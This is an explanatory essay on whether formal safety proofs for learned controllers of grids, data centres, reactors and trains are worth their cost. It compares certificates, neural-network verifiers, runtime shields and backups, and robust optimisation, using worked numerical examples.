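Sakura's main rule was that the AI should never be the only safety barrier. The simplest barrier is a hard limit on what the controller can do. Suppose a neural network controls the battery on the edge of town and outputs a charging rate of 5 MW when demand is 6 MW. A line of code can cap the rate at 9 MW minus demand, here 3 MW. Engineers call this projection onto the allowed actions. If demand rises by no more than 1 MW in half an hour, the cable is as safe as it would be with a certified network, even though nobody has proved anything about this one. If someone proved that the line of code works, it would count as a formally certified shield.

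Projection is harder when a limit applies to something the controller can't set directly. Luo and colleagues' controller had 59 limits on its actions, which the software could enforce absolutely. It had another 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures, and could only predict whether it would meet those. It broke these 24 limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

Another safeguard is to return control to the old system. In Google's data centres, the local control system rechecked every instruction before carrying it out. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the software switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the old rules at any time. ENEOS kept its alarms and interlocks, which act automatically when the plant approaches a dangerous condition, and its operators could stop the AI.

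Human approval can catch strange behaviour before it does harm, but it takes a lot of work. Google moved to autonomous control partly because operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. People may also distrust an action because it is unfamiliar. During the 35-day run at ENEOS, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

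*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, proposes an intermediate step called shadow mode. The controller receives live data and makes decisions, but the operators only record these decisions and compare them with the existing system's. After that, the controller would run a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode has no risk, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to the controller's decisions.

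In the value formula, these safeguards often reduce *L*, the loss from a failure, more than *p*, its probability. An operator may then accept a controller without knowing *p* precisely. Four years without a failure at one plant shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 0.75 a year. That uncertainty hardly matters if interlocks ensure that a failure wastes only an hour's steam. A proof is worth most when no safeguard can limit the damage, because the uncertainty then matters a great deal.

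Safeguards also reduce savings. Gamble and Gao restricted their system to a narrower operating range than it could have used and accepted smaller energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A proof might have let them widen it sooner, so some of the forgone savings could count as a benefit of having one. They don't say how large the forgone savings were.

Someone has to write down the limits even when there is no proof. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable but had trouble listing every rule in advance. Some rules were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations left no allowed action. A team writing a formal specification would have the same difficulty.

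### Whether missing guarantees keep learned control out

PSAL Oxford blame missing safety guarantees for the lack of multi-agent RL on the grid. This explanation would not hold for learned control in industry generally, since ENEOS has used RL for years and Google let an unverified neural network control cooling in several data centres.

But a distillation column and a cooling plant each have staff on site and a familiar way of operating without AI, unlike the millions of small devices that PSAL Oxford want to coordinate. Stopping one car charger is a safe fallback, but a million chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each use 7 gigawatts, and stopping them all at once could disturb the grid. Ordinary safeguards may not be enough here, so a proof could make a real difference.

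The lack of adoption may have other causes. Sakura says his company didn't want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well, and a proof wouldn't change that. In buildings, MPC usually performs at least as well as RL, so owners have little reason to switch. In power flow, developers can meet feasibility requirements with a final solver step, without proving anything about the neural network.

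PSAL Oxford's claim is plausible for large networks of devices, but so far unproven. The best evidence for it would be an operator that had rejected a learned controller despite its demonstrated saving, then accepted it once it had a proof. Their project page names no such operator.

### Optimisation code written by AI

Language models can improve conventional software. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that AlphaEvolve improved delivery routes at FM Logistic by 10.4 per cent over a heavily optimised earlier solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. At an illustrative £1 per kilometre, even this large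 percentage improvement would save only about £15,000 a year.

Both results are the company's own claims, and it gives no lower bound on the cost of the best possible schedule or route. The FM Logistic baseline sounds strong, but without a bound an outsider can't tell how much a good mixed-integer program would have saved. *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) uses a weaker baseline for a similar task, placing virtual machines on servers. Language models spent 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or roughly 7 to 10 hours, improving a placement rule. The researchers compared that rule with BestFit, a simple rule that chooses the server with the highest current allocation.

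The Borg rule is a simple heuristic, according to Google DeepMind, so no neural network has to run when Borg schedules a job. Engineers can test the rule like any other code. It belongs with conventional methods in a comparison of controllers, even though an AI system found it.

A language model can also write the optimisation model from an engineer's description. Mistakes in this model are harder to catch, because a solver checks a plan only against the constraints it receives. If the language model leaves out the limit on the battery's cable, the solver can prove a plan optimal even though following it would overheat the cable. An engineer still has to check the optimisation model, for example by running it on past days with known problems.

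If AI can do this work reliably, conventional control will become cheaper. The MPC project in a commercial building took 239 person-days, including 79 on the model and 30 on the control software. Halving both would reduce the total to about 185 days. At £400 a day, and with savings of £13,000 a year, the owner would recover the cost in 5.7 years instead of 7.4.

Verified controllers would benefit too, since Dalrymple's gatekeeper relies on frontier models to help write the world model. But only some of this help would increase their lead. In the invented example, the verified learned controller led the conventional optimiser by £0.47m a year. Suppose each spends £0.3m a year on its model, and the verified controller spends another £0.2m on proofs. If AI halves all these costs, the verified controller saves £0.25m and the conventional optimiser £0.15m, so the lead grows only to £0.57m. If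 AI also improves the conventional optimiser's model enough to save another £0.2m a year, the lead shrinks to £0.37m. A study that gave AI help only to the verified controller would report a lead of £0.72m.

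## Checking what the formal guarantee covers and what it costs

The learned controller at ENEOS has run for more than four years behind alarms and interlocks, without any proof about its neural network. Even a proof about the network alone wouldn't show that the plant is safe. The battery's certificate, for example, combined a limit on the network's output with a limit on how fast demand can rise. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), an overview, therefore treats verifying networks separately from verifying whole control systems.

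### Functions that prove safety

An engineer can't check every path a plant might take, because there are infinitely many and they never end. Instead, engineers usually find a function that assigns a number to each state, and prove for every state how that number changes from one moment to the next. The result then holds along every path.

A Lyapunov function *V* proves stability if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). If *V* falls everywhere except at the target, the system approaches the target. The stability proof for MPC uses the optimal cost as *V*. For a learned controller, *V* is often a second neural network, trained alongside the first.

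Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, design some of their networks so that *V* is positive away from the target whatever the training produces. For those networks, they only have to prove that *V* falls. They divide the states into cells and use a solver, CPLEX, to find the largest change in *V* within each cell. If that change is negative, the proof holds for that cell. SEMO tested CPLEX for scheduling power stations, so conventional optimisation software is checking the neural controller. The proof can't show that the system settles exactly on the target, because they leave out a small area around it where the fall in *V* is too slight to verify reliably.

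A barrier certificate proves that the system never enters a forbidden region. It is a function *h* that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every forbidden one. It must also satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≤ −γ*h*

in every state, for some positive number γ. While *h* is negative it may rise, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it can't rise at all.

The train approaching the end of its track makes a good example. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, and *d* metres remain. Take *h* = *v*²/2 − *d*, which is positive if the train can no longer stop in time. With acceleration *a*, negative for braking, *h* changes at the rate *va* + *v*, because the distance shrinks at the rate *v*. The condition becomes

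*a* ≤ −1 + γ(*d* − *v*²/2)/*v*.

If γ is 0.1 and the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, it may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared (m/s²) with 600 metres left. It may only hold its speed with 400 metres left, and it must brake at 0.75 m/s² or harder with 250 metres left. With 200 metres left it must brake at 1 m/s², which is the most its brakes can do, so there is always a permitted action. Any controller that obeys this rule will stop the train in time, whether an engineer wrote the controller or a machine learned it. Verifying a neural network means showing that it obeys the rule for every possible speed and distance.

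Some disturbances are random and have no useful upper limit. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this case. This is a function of the system's state, and finding one proves that, with a probability of at least *p*, the system reaches its target without first entering an unsafe region. The function must never be negative, and it must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the target or the function reaches 1/(1 − *p*), the function's expected value must fall by at least some fixed amount at every step.

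If *p* is 0.9, the unsafe states have a value of at least 10. If more than a tenth of runs reached 10, the average over all runs would be above 1, but it started at 1 or less and can't rise. So at most a tenth of runs become unsafe. The steady fall also prevents a run from wandering forever, so the remaining runs reach the target. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to systems that change continuously.

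### Checking a network by hand

A very small network is enough to show why verification takes so much computing. Suppose the heated room, with disturbances of up to 0.5 °C an hour, has a learned controller with a single neuron. At temperature *T*, it supplies

heat = 2.6 − 0.9 × max(0, *T* − 18.5).

The room must stay between 18 and 20 °C. The barrier function is the distance of *T* from 19 °C, minus 1. Because the temperature changes in hourly steps, the proof has to show that every temperature in the permitted range leads to another in the range an hour later. Before any disturbance, the next temperature is 0.9*T* plus the heat. This sum must be between 18.5 and 19.5 °C, which leaves 0.5 °C at each end for the disturbance.

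The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of each part of the formula in turn. If *T* is between 18 and 20, then 0.9*T* is between 16.2 and 18, and the heat is between 1.25 and 2.6. The sum is then between 17.45 and 20.6, which is too wide for the proof. The range is this wide because the method bounds the two terms separately, although the heat is low exactly when the room is warm. A verifier can fix this by splitting the temperature range into slices. Seven are enough, one from 18 to 18.5 °C and six of a quarter of a degree each.

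A better method tracks how the heat depends on the temperature, so it needs only two cases. Below 18.5 °C the neuron is off, and the sum is between 18.8 and 19.25 °C. Above 18.5 °C the neuron is on, the two terms in *T* cancel, and the sum is always 19.25 °C. With the disturbance, the next temperature is between 18.3 and 19.75 °C, which completes the proof.

α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, combines linear bounds like these with branching on neurons that could be on or off. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to put Lyapunov, barrier and other control problems into a form it accepts. Larger problems are harder in two ways. Seven slices for one variable become 117,649 cells for six variables, and each extra neuron can double the number of on/off cases.

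### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of verification with results from an annual competition, in which thirteen tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost. In one set of problems, the tools had to check whether safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables held throughout a bounded state space. Three tools settled all twelve cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

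In 2026, three tools also settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took days and others never finished.

Larger networks are still hard to verify. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of the questions overall and on 14 per cent for the hardest network. Each question concerned only small changes to a single image, whereas a control certificate has to cover every state in which the plant might operate.

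One set of power-grid problems in the competition uses neural networks that predict solutions to AC optimal power flow. The verifier has to show that a network's answer doesn't break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance. It has to show this only for small changes around a pattern of demand with a known solution, so a proof for one pattern doesn't cover the others.

Decentralised control may allow larger systems. Dawson and colleagues cite work on neural certificates for more than 1,000 agents, each with its own controller. That is encouraging for PSAL Oxford's plan to coordinate millions of devices, but millions is a large step up from 1,000. Batteries and car chargers all affect the frequency of the same grid, so treating each device as though it interacts only with its neighbours may not work.

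The verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. The organisers don't yet require tools to back up a claimed proof with evidence that another program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Without that evidence, anyone who relies on a claimed proof has to trust a large program, much as with a MIP solver's bound, and Dalrymple's gatekeeper would not accept the proof.

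Rounding adds another gap, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues found no complete solution for cases very close to a limit. In practice, an engineer can ask for a proof that leaves a small margin.

### The price of being provable

A network that performs well may still be impossible to verify. Žikelić and colleagues trained controllers for three simulated tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a limit of three hours. In the first experiment, they gave each controller 100 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, then continued training it together with its certificate. In the second, they gave it only 20 rounds, then tried to find a certificate both with the controller fixed and with the controller allowed to change. The table shows the highest probability they could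 prove.

| Task | 100 rounds, then trained with certificate | 20 rounds, then fixed | 20 rounds, then trained with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 93.3% | Failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | Failed | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | Failed | 80.9% |

The fixed controllers had little training, so their failure doesn't prove that a good controller would fail too. But it suggests that an operator can't count on buying an unverified controller and adding the proof later. The proven probabilities of safety are also low for anything dangerous. Dalrymple's example specification allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. To prove that bound, a supermartingale would have to rise from 1 in the starting states to 10,000 in the unsafe ones. Checking a function that steep would probably require a much finer grid.

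These figures measure how much the researchers could prove, but not how much control performance they gave up to prove it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) comes closer to the comparison an operator needs, because it tests a certified network directly against MPC. The network is trained to copy a robust MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. The MPC design treats the network's copying error as one more disturbance, so its guarantees carry over to the network provided the error never exceeds 0.05, or a tenth of the control range.

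The argument for this bound is short. Suppose every state is within a distance δ of some training point. The error is then at most

error at the training point + (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × δ,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the steepest rates at which the outputs of the MPC controller and the network can change. Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01 at the training points and used rates of 3.15 and 3.5. That leaves 0.04 for the second term, so δ is 0.04 ÷ 6.65, or about 0.006. Covering the states this densely took 6.4 million training points, and a solver had to work out the MPC controller's action at each one.

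That is about 37 hours of computing at the MPC controller's average solving time. A fifth variable with the same spacing would multiply the number of points by about 50 and increase the time to about 11 weeks, unless several computers shared the work. The computing must be done before the controller goes into service, and again if the plant changes enough to need a new MPC design.

In operation, the network took 0.59 milliseconds to choose an action, about 35 times faster than MPC, which took 20.73. Both controllers followed almost the same paths and neither broke a limit in 100 simulated runs. But the reactor needs a new action only every 30 seconds, so MPC was already fast enough. The network would be more useful on a cheap chip or on a machine that needs hundreds of decisions a second.

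The network is a copy of the MPC controller, so it can't be expected to control the reactor better. To allow for copying error, the MPC controller keeps its planned actions 0.05 away from each end of the control range, which rules out a fifth of the range. A robust MPC controller without this margin might have performed better, but the comparison can't show whether it would, because the MPC controller in the test had the same margin.

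The certificate also depends on the rate of 3.15, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated by testing the MPC controller at 10,000 states. The true rate could be higher between those states. The network fitted its training points more closely than required, so the bound still holds if the true rate is below about 4.6.

None of these experiments compares a verified controller that learned its own strategy with a well-tuned MPC controller on the same plant. That comparison would show whether learning still has an advantage over MPC after verification.

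### Guarding a network at run time

An engineer can avoid most of this work by leaving the network unverified and checking its actions as it runs. The Simplex architecture has an unverified controller, a simple backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the decision module checks before each step whether one more step under the unverified controller would leave the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe from then on. If not, the module switches to the backup.

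For the train, the backup is full braking, which takes 200 metres to stop it from 20 metres per second. With 225 metres left, another second at that speed would leave 205 metres, so the decision module lets the network keep control. A second later, the train has 205 metres left and holding its speed would leave only 185. The backup therefore takes over and stops the train with 5 metres to spare, without anyone having to prove anything about the network, whatever its size.

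*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. A backup doesn't always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. In its case studies, neural networks avoid collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. MPC does the same for a group of robots.

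A barrier function can also guard a network by projecting its actions onto the permitted ones. This gives a smoother ride than a sudden switch, but the journey can take longer. With γ at 0.1, the train must start slowing 400 metres from the buffers, compared with 205 metres under the Simplex design. With γ at 1, it can hold its speed until 220 metres. All three versions stop the train in time, so much of the lost performance depends on how well the guard is tuned.

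Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by blocking actions that could violate a formal specification, often during training as well as after deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports that shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment and learned better in most. This result fits Dalrymple's argument about training with a verifier.

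A shield can also make performance worse. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), a vehicle whose movements are uncertain has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield sends it back to recharge before it strays too far. In runs of only 13 steps, an unshielded vehicle often reached the goal by taking a risk, while the shielded one never reached it. The difference faded in longer runs. An operator with tight deadlines could therefore lose much more performance from the same shield than one with more time.

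*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) suggests relaxing the shield when the learner stops making progress and tightening it again afterwards, which recovers performance by accepting more risk. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that a controller trained with a shield still needs the shield during deployment to guarantee safety.

The guarantee holds only while the guard itself works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller. That protection is lost if an operating system fault stops the backup or the decision module. The guarantee also depends on accurate sensors. If the train's position sensor overstates the remaining distance by 10 metres, a stop planned with 5 metres to spare becomes a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic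 Shields* (2023) addresses noisy sensors by weighing how likely each action is to be safe, whereas earlier shields classed each action as either safe or unsafe.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Guarantee | What it establishes | Relative to which model | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP bound | No plan can cost less than a stated amount | The costs, constraints and forecasts in the program | A missing constraint, a wrong forecast or a solver error |
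| Robust MPC proof | The plant stays within its limits at every step | A plant model with a bound on disturbances | A larger disturbance, a wrong model or a software fault |
| Neural certificate | The network keeps the plant safe or brings it to a target, sometimes only with a minimum probability | A plant model that the verifier can handle, with bounded or random disturbances | A wrong model, a verifier error or any retraining of the network |
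| Run-time monitor and backup | The backup can always take over in time | A model of the plant under the backup | A fault in the backup, monitor or sensors, or a wrong model |
| Statistical test | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | No plant model, but the test conditions must match those in service | New conditions, or test results that depend on each other |

The reactor test in the last row covered 16,000 steps without a violation, but those steps came from 100 runs, and the steps within a run depend on each other. Treated as 100 random runs, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 3 per cent of runs fail. Concluding that fewer than 1 in 5,000 steps breaks a limit would require the steps to be independent. The system itself can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that completes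 a million safe miles, after which other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

### The world-model objection

The main objection to formal guarantees is that a proof is only as reliable as its world model. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that models are usually imperfect approximations of real systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for a model the main downside of its method. The battery's cable overheated because demand jumped by 2 MW instead of the 1 MW the model assumed.

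Changing a model to make a proof easier can make the model less accurate. One problem in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a small drone. The problem's designers replaced the equations of flight with a neural network trained to approximate them, because verifiers handle simple neurons better than sines and cosines. A proof then applies to the network, and extending it to the drone still requires a bound on the difference between the two.

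One reply is to include the uncertainty in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all relevant effects of the system and, where feasible, overestimates the range of possible outcomes. The one-neuron controller would remain safe with disturbances of up to 0.75 °C instead of 0.5 °C, so the model could overestimate them somewhat without invalidating the guarantee. The best possible controller would aim for 19 °C every hour and could tolerate disturbances of up to 1 °C. No controller can guarantee the temperature against larger ones, because the band is only 2 °C wide. If a cautious model includes them, the operator has to widen the band, improve the insulation or accept a guarantee with a probability below 1.

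Another reply is to rely on a monitor and a backup, as the gatekeeper does. But the monitor detects a wrong model only after an unexpected disturbance. That works if the plant can tolerate one bad step, as a room usually can, but the train may not be able to.

The backup should therefore rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller. If wet rails cut the train's braking to 0.7 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 286 metres instead of 200. A backup designed for wet rails is also safe on dry ones, but it makes the train brake 86 metres earlier than necessary on dry days. These replies make the objection less serious, but each either reduces performance or requires further modelling.

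The objection applies equally to MPC, so it is no reason to prefer a conventional controller with a proof to a learned one. But when the plant changes, an engineer can edit the MPC model, recalculate its safety margins and redeploy the controller. A neural certificate applies only to one network and one model, so the engineer has to verify the network again and may have to retrain it. *VeRecycle* (2025) proposes a way to reclaim guarantees for a changed system, which could reduce this work.

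### Modelling costs and AI proof-writing

A proof needs both a model and a justified bound on the model's error. In the reactor example, that meant estimating how strongly each action affects the plant, how steeply the MPC controller responds, and from which states it can operate safely. Robust MPC needs some of this work too, so only part of it is specific to the neural network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that building a model for a shield is worth the effort where learning has to be safe.

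Finding the proof used to take a lot of work. Dawson and colleagues describe how engineers once designed certificates by hand for each system, which took intuition and luck. Later methods automated the search, but only for systems with polynomial equations, and they worked poorly with many variables. Training a neural network to be the certificate removes much of the manual work but makes the final check harder.

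AI systems are now also reducing the cost of verification software. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was "vibe-coded", meaning that its developers had an AI system write the code from their instructions. It settled 3,108 cases in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, settled 1,378, but it attempted about half as many sets of problems and ran without a graphics processor.

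This is good evidence that AI can make verifiers cheaper to build, but weaker evidence about the total cost of a guarantee, because the competition gave every entrant a finished network and specification. An operator has to pay for both, and for measurements of how far the plant can depart from its model. Neither a faster verifier nor an AI system that writes proofs can provide those measurements.

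## Pricing the guarantee

However cheap proofs become, a guarantee earns money only if it changes what the operator does or makes the system fail less often. The operator might hold a thinner safety margin, approve an automatic controller they would otherwise have refused, suffer fewer serious failures, or let engineers make improvements that had seemed too risky. Each gain has its own formula, in which *G* is the yearly cost of the guarantee, including the proof, the evidence for the world model and any performance lost to verification.

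### Thinner safety margins

A safety margin is capacity or performance that an operator deliberately leaves unused. If one unit of margin costs *c* a year and a proof lets the operator remove *m* units, the proof is worth

*cm* − *G*.

This is positive only if the operator was holding enough of its margin to cover doubts that the proof resolves. A power grid operator, for example, keeps spare generating capacity in reserve in case supply falls short. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500 MW, covering 99.9 per cent of hours takes a reserve of 3.09 standard deviations, or 1,545 MW. A better forecast with a standard deviation of 400 MW would cut the reserve to 1,236 MW. At an invented price of £5 per megawatt per hour, that would save £13.5m a year without any proof.

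Now suppose the controller also makes errors, with a standard deviation of 150 MW. If these are independent of the forecast errors, the combined standard deviation is √(500² + 150²) = 522 MW, so the operator needs 1,613 MW of reserve.

| Change | Reserve | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,613 MW | – |
| A proof eliminates the controller's errors | 1,545 MW | £3.0m |
| A better forecast, with the controller's errors unchanged | 1,320 MW | £12.8m |
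| Both | 1,236 MW | £16.5m |

The controller's errors are almost a third as large as the forecast's, but eliminating them cuts the reserve by only 4 per cent.

An operator who doesn't know how large the controller's errors are can't do this calculation, and might add 300 MW of reserve to be safe. A proof that made the whole 300 MW unnecessary would save £13.1m a year, about as much as the better forecast. But today's reserve can't include an allowance for a learned controller that nobody has installed, so for such an operator the proof would only avoid an increase in the reserve.

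*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues that grid operators are cautious because they don't know in detail how close they might be to a blackout. They keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable energy is available, and some of that renewable energy is wasted. A proof about the controller wouldn't resolve this uncertainty about the state of the grid, but better measurements and more frequent forecasts would, whoever or whatever controls the grid. Dalrymple also expects efficiency gains from AI that monitors the weather, forecasts demand and makes better use of batteries, but those gains come from learning and optimisation rather than from the proof.

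Operators could still use formal methods to find out how close the grid is to a blackout. A proven stopping distance lets a train brake later safely, and the equivalent for a grid would be a proven set of states from which the operator can always avoid a blackout. This might free up a good deal of reserve, but the proof would be about the grid, so a human operator or an MPC controller could use it too. It would make formal methods more valuable without giving a verified neural network any advantage over conventional control.

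Aviation has the clearest precedent for tying a physical margin to the reliability of a control system. Some aircraft have load alleviation systems, which move the control surfaces to reduce the strain on the wings. If such a system fails, the structure must bear the extra load. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness standards* include a special condition for the Boeing 737-900ER that relates the structural strength required in a system failure to the probability of that failure. EASA, the European regulator, has its own criteria for aircraft with autopilots, load alleviation and similar systems in *K25.1 General* (2005).

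A designer who can show that a failure is very unlikely may be able to build a lighter structure. But the probability of failure has to include every cause, and a proof about the software wouldn't make a broken sensor or a leaking hydraulic line any less likely. The rules also apply to systems without AI.

### Robust optimisation

An operator can also protect against uncertainty without AI by using robust optimisation, which looks for the cheapest plan that works in every case within a stated uncertainty set. This protection usually makes the plan more expensive. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the extra cost the price of robustness in a 2004 paper of that name.

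Suppose a grid has 100 wind farms, each of which may produce up to 10 MW more or less than forecast. Protection against the worst case at all of them takes 1,000 MW of reserve. Bertsimas and Sim's method replaces this with a "budget of uncertainty", written Γ, which is the number of farms that the plan allows to hit their worst case at the same time. The reserve is then 10 × Γ MW. If the errors are independent, and as likely to be high as low, the probability that the reserve is too small is at most

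exp(−Γ²/2*n*),

where *n* is the number of farms. At £5 per megawatt per hour, the planner can choose between these options:

| Farms at their worst case (Γ) | Reserve | Price of robustness per hour | Highest probability of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 MW | £1,000 | 13.5% |
| 30 | 300 MW | £1,500 | 1.1% |
| 38 | 380 MW | £1,900 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1,000 MW | £5,000 | 0 |

Going from 38 farms to 100 costs another £3,100 an hour, or £27m a year, to remove a risk of less than 1 in 1,000. In a survey of the field, Bertsimas (2011) describes the budget as letting the designer choose the trade-off between robustness and performance, and the level of probabilistic protection.

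The planner can use this bound without knowing the exact distribution of the errors, but knowing more about it reduces the capacity needed. If every error within the 10 MW range were equally likely, about 180 MW would cover 99.9 per cent of hours. The bound also assumes that errors at different farms are independent, and a storm can shut down many neighbouring farms at once. If all 100 farms always fell short together, the planner would need the full 1,000 MW.

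Besides adding reserve, a full scheduling program can rely less on the farms with the most uncertain output or switch on a different power station. Bertsimas and Sim's formulation keeps the constraints linear, so an ordinary MIP solver can handle it and still report an optimality gap.

This sets a demanding baseline for a verified learned controller. If the controller provided the same 99.9 per cent protection for £1,800 an hour, its makers could truthfully claim that it saves £3,200 an hour compared with worst-case planning, but it would save only £100 an hour compared with the plan that budgets for 38 farms.

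### Permission to automate

Let *a* be the probability that the operator installs a learned controller without a proof, and *b* the probability with one. If the verified controller is worth *V* a year before the cost of the guarantee, and the best alternative is worth *A*, then permission is worth

(*b* − *a*)(*V* − *A*) − *G*.

Suppose the verified controller would save £10m a year compared with present operation, and the proof raises the probability of approval from 20 to 50 per cent. If the operator would otherwise change nothing, the proof is worth £3m a year before its cost. If the operator would otherwise install an MPC controller that saves £9m a year, the proof is worth only £0.3m. A proof costing £0.5m a year would therefore be worth buying only in the first case. The developer also has to pay for the proof before finding out whether the operator will accept it.

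There is little direct evidence for *b* − *a* in physical systems. The nearest evidence comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that AWS engineers have used formal specifications since 2011. Engineers used to change the index that tracks 400 trillion objects in Amazon's S3 storage service only three or four times a year, because each change needed so much care and testing. With a formal specification and automated reasoning, they could ship improvements every one to two months, according to AWS's *An unexpected discovery* (2024).

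The formal work may not explain the whole gain. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe many other improvements in testing at AWS over the past 15 years, including simulators that control the exact order of events and automatic generation of test inputs. An operator that adopted only these might also have changed its software more often.

Another AWS project gives a better idea of what it takes to win approval. AWS's authorization engine decides whether to allow each request, over a billion times a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how they spent four years replacing the engine with one they had proved correct. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, then translated it into Java, the language of the old engine.

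The people who ran the old engine weren't Dafny experts, so the team built its own translator to produce Java that those people could read and review. It then tested the new engine in shadow mode on real requests, and the final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ of them. The team split its work about equally between the specification, code and proofs, the translator, and testing. So even at a company with unusual expertise in formal methods, the proof was only part of what persuaded people to switch.

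The testing also found mistakes in the specification. To keep the proofs simple, the team had decided that dates didn't need to be accurate to the millisecond. The old engine used milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes gave different answers. A proof couldn't have caught this mistake, because the new engine met its specification. A power company would probably want a long trial too, even with a valid certificate.

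The conventional alternatives to a proof are the safeguards that let Google and ENEOS install learned controllers without one. A proof adds value only where these safeguards aren't enough to win approval, or where they cost more than the proof.

### Avoided losses

A proof that reduces the yearly probability of a serious failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is worth

(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* − *G*,

where *L* is the loss from one failure. Only failures that the proof can prevent count towards the reduction. If a blackout would cost £2bn and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £10m a year. If controller errors cause a tenth of that risk, a perfect proof about the controller is worth at most £1m a year.

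Dalrymple's examples show why the cause of an avoided loss matters. He opens with the Iberian blackout of April 2025 and a substation fire that closed Heathrow Airport for a day. For Heathrow, he suggests an AI system that watches for signs of transformer failure, such as ageing oil and worn insulation. If the system had raised the alarm in time, its prediction would have prevented the loss. A proof about a controller can't stop insulation from wearing out, so it would deserve credit only if the airport's electricity supplier had refused to use the warning system without it. A system that only raises alarms is fairly easy to try without a proof.

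The probabilities are harder to estimate than the loss. Dalrymple says that nuclear standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 a year. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence from operating experience alone would take about 30,000 failure-free years. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of rare failures from the probabilities of more common events.

Suppose an accident requires both a controller and its backup to fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in a million. But if a single software update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling both, the probability of an accident is about a hundred times higher. A proof that no update can do this would be very valuable. A proof that the controller never fails would also rule out the accident, even with the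 backup disabled, provided the proof still held after the update.

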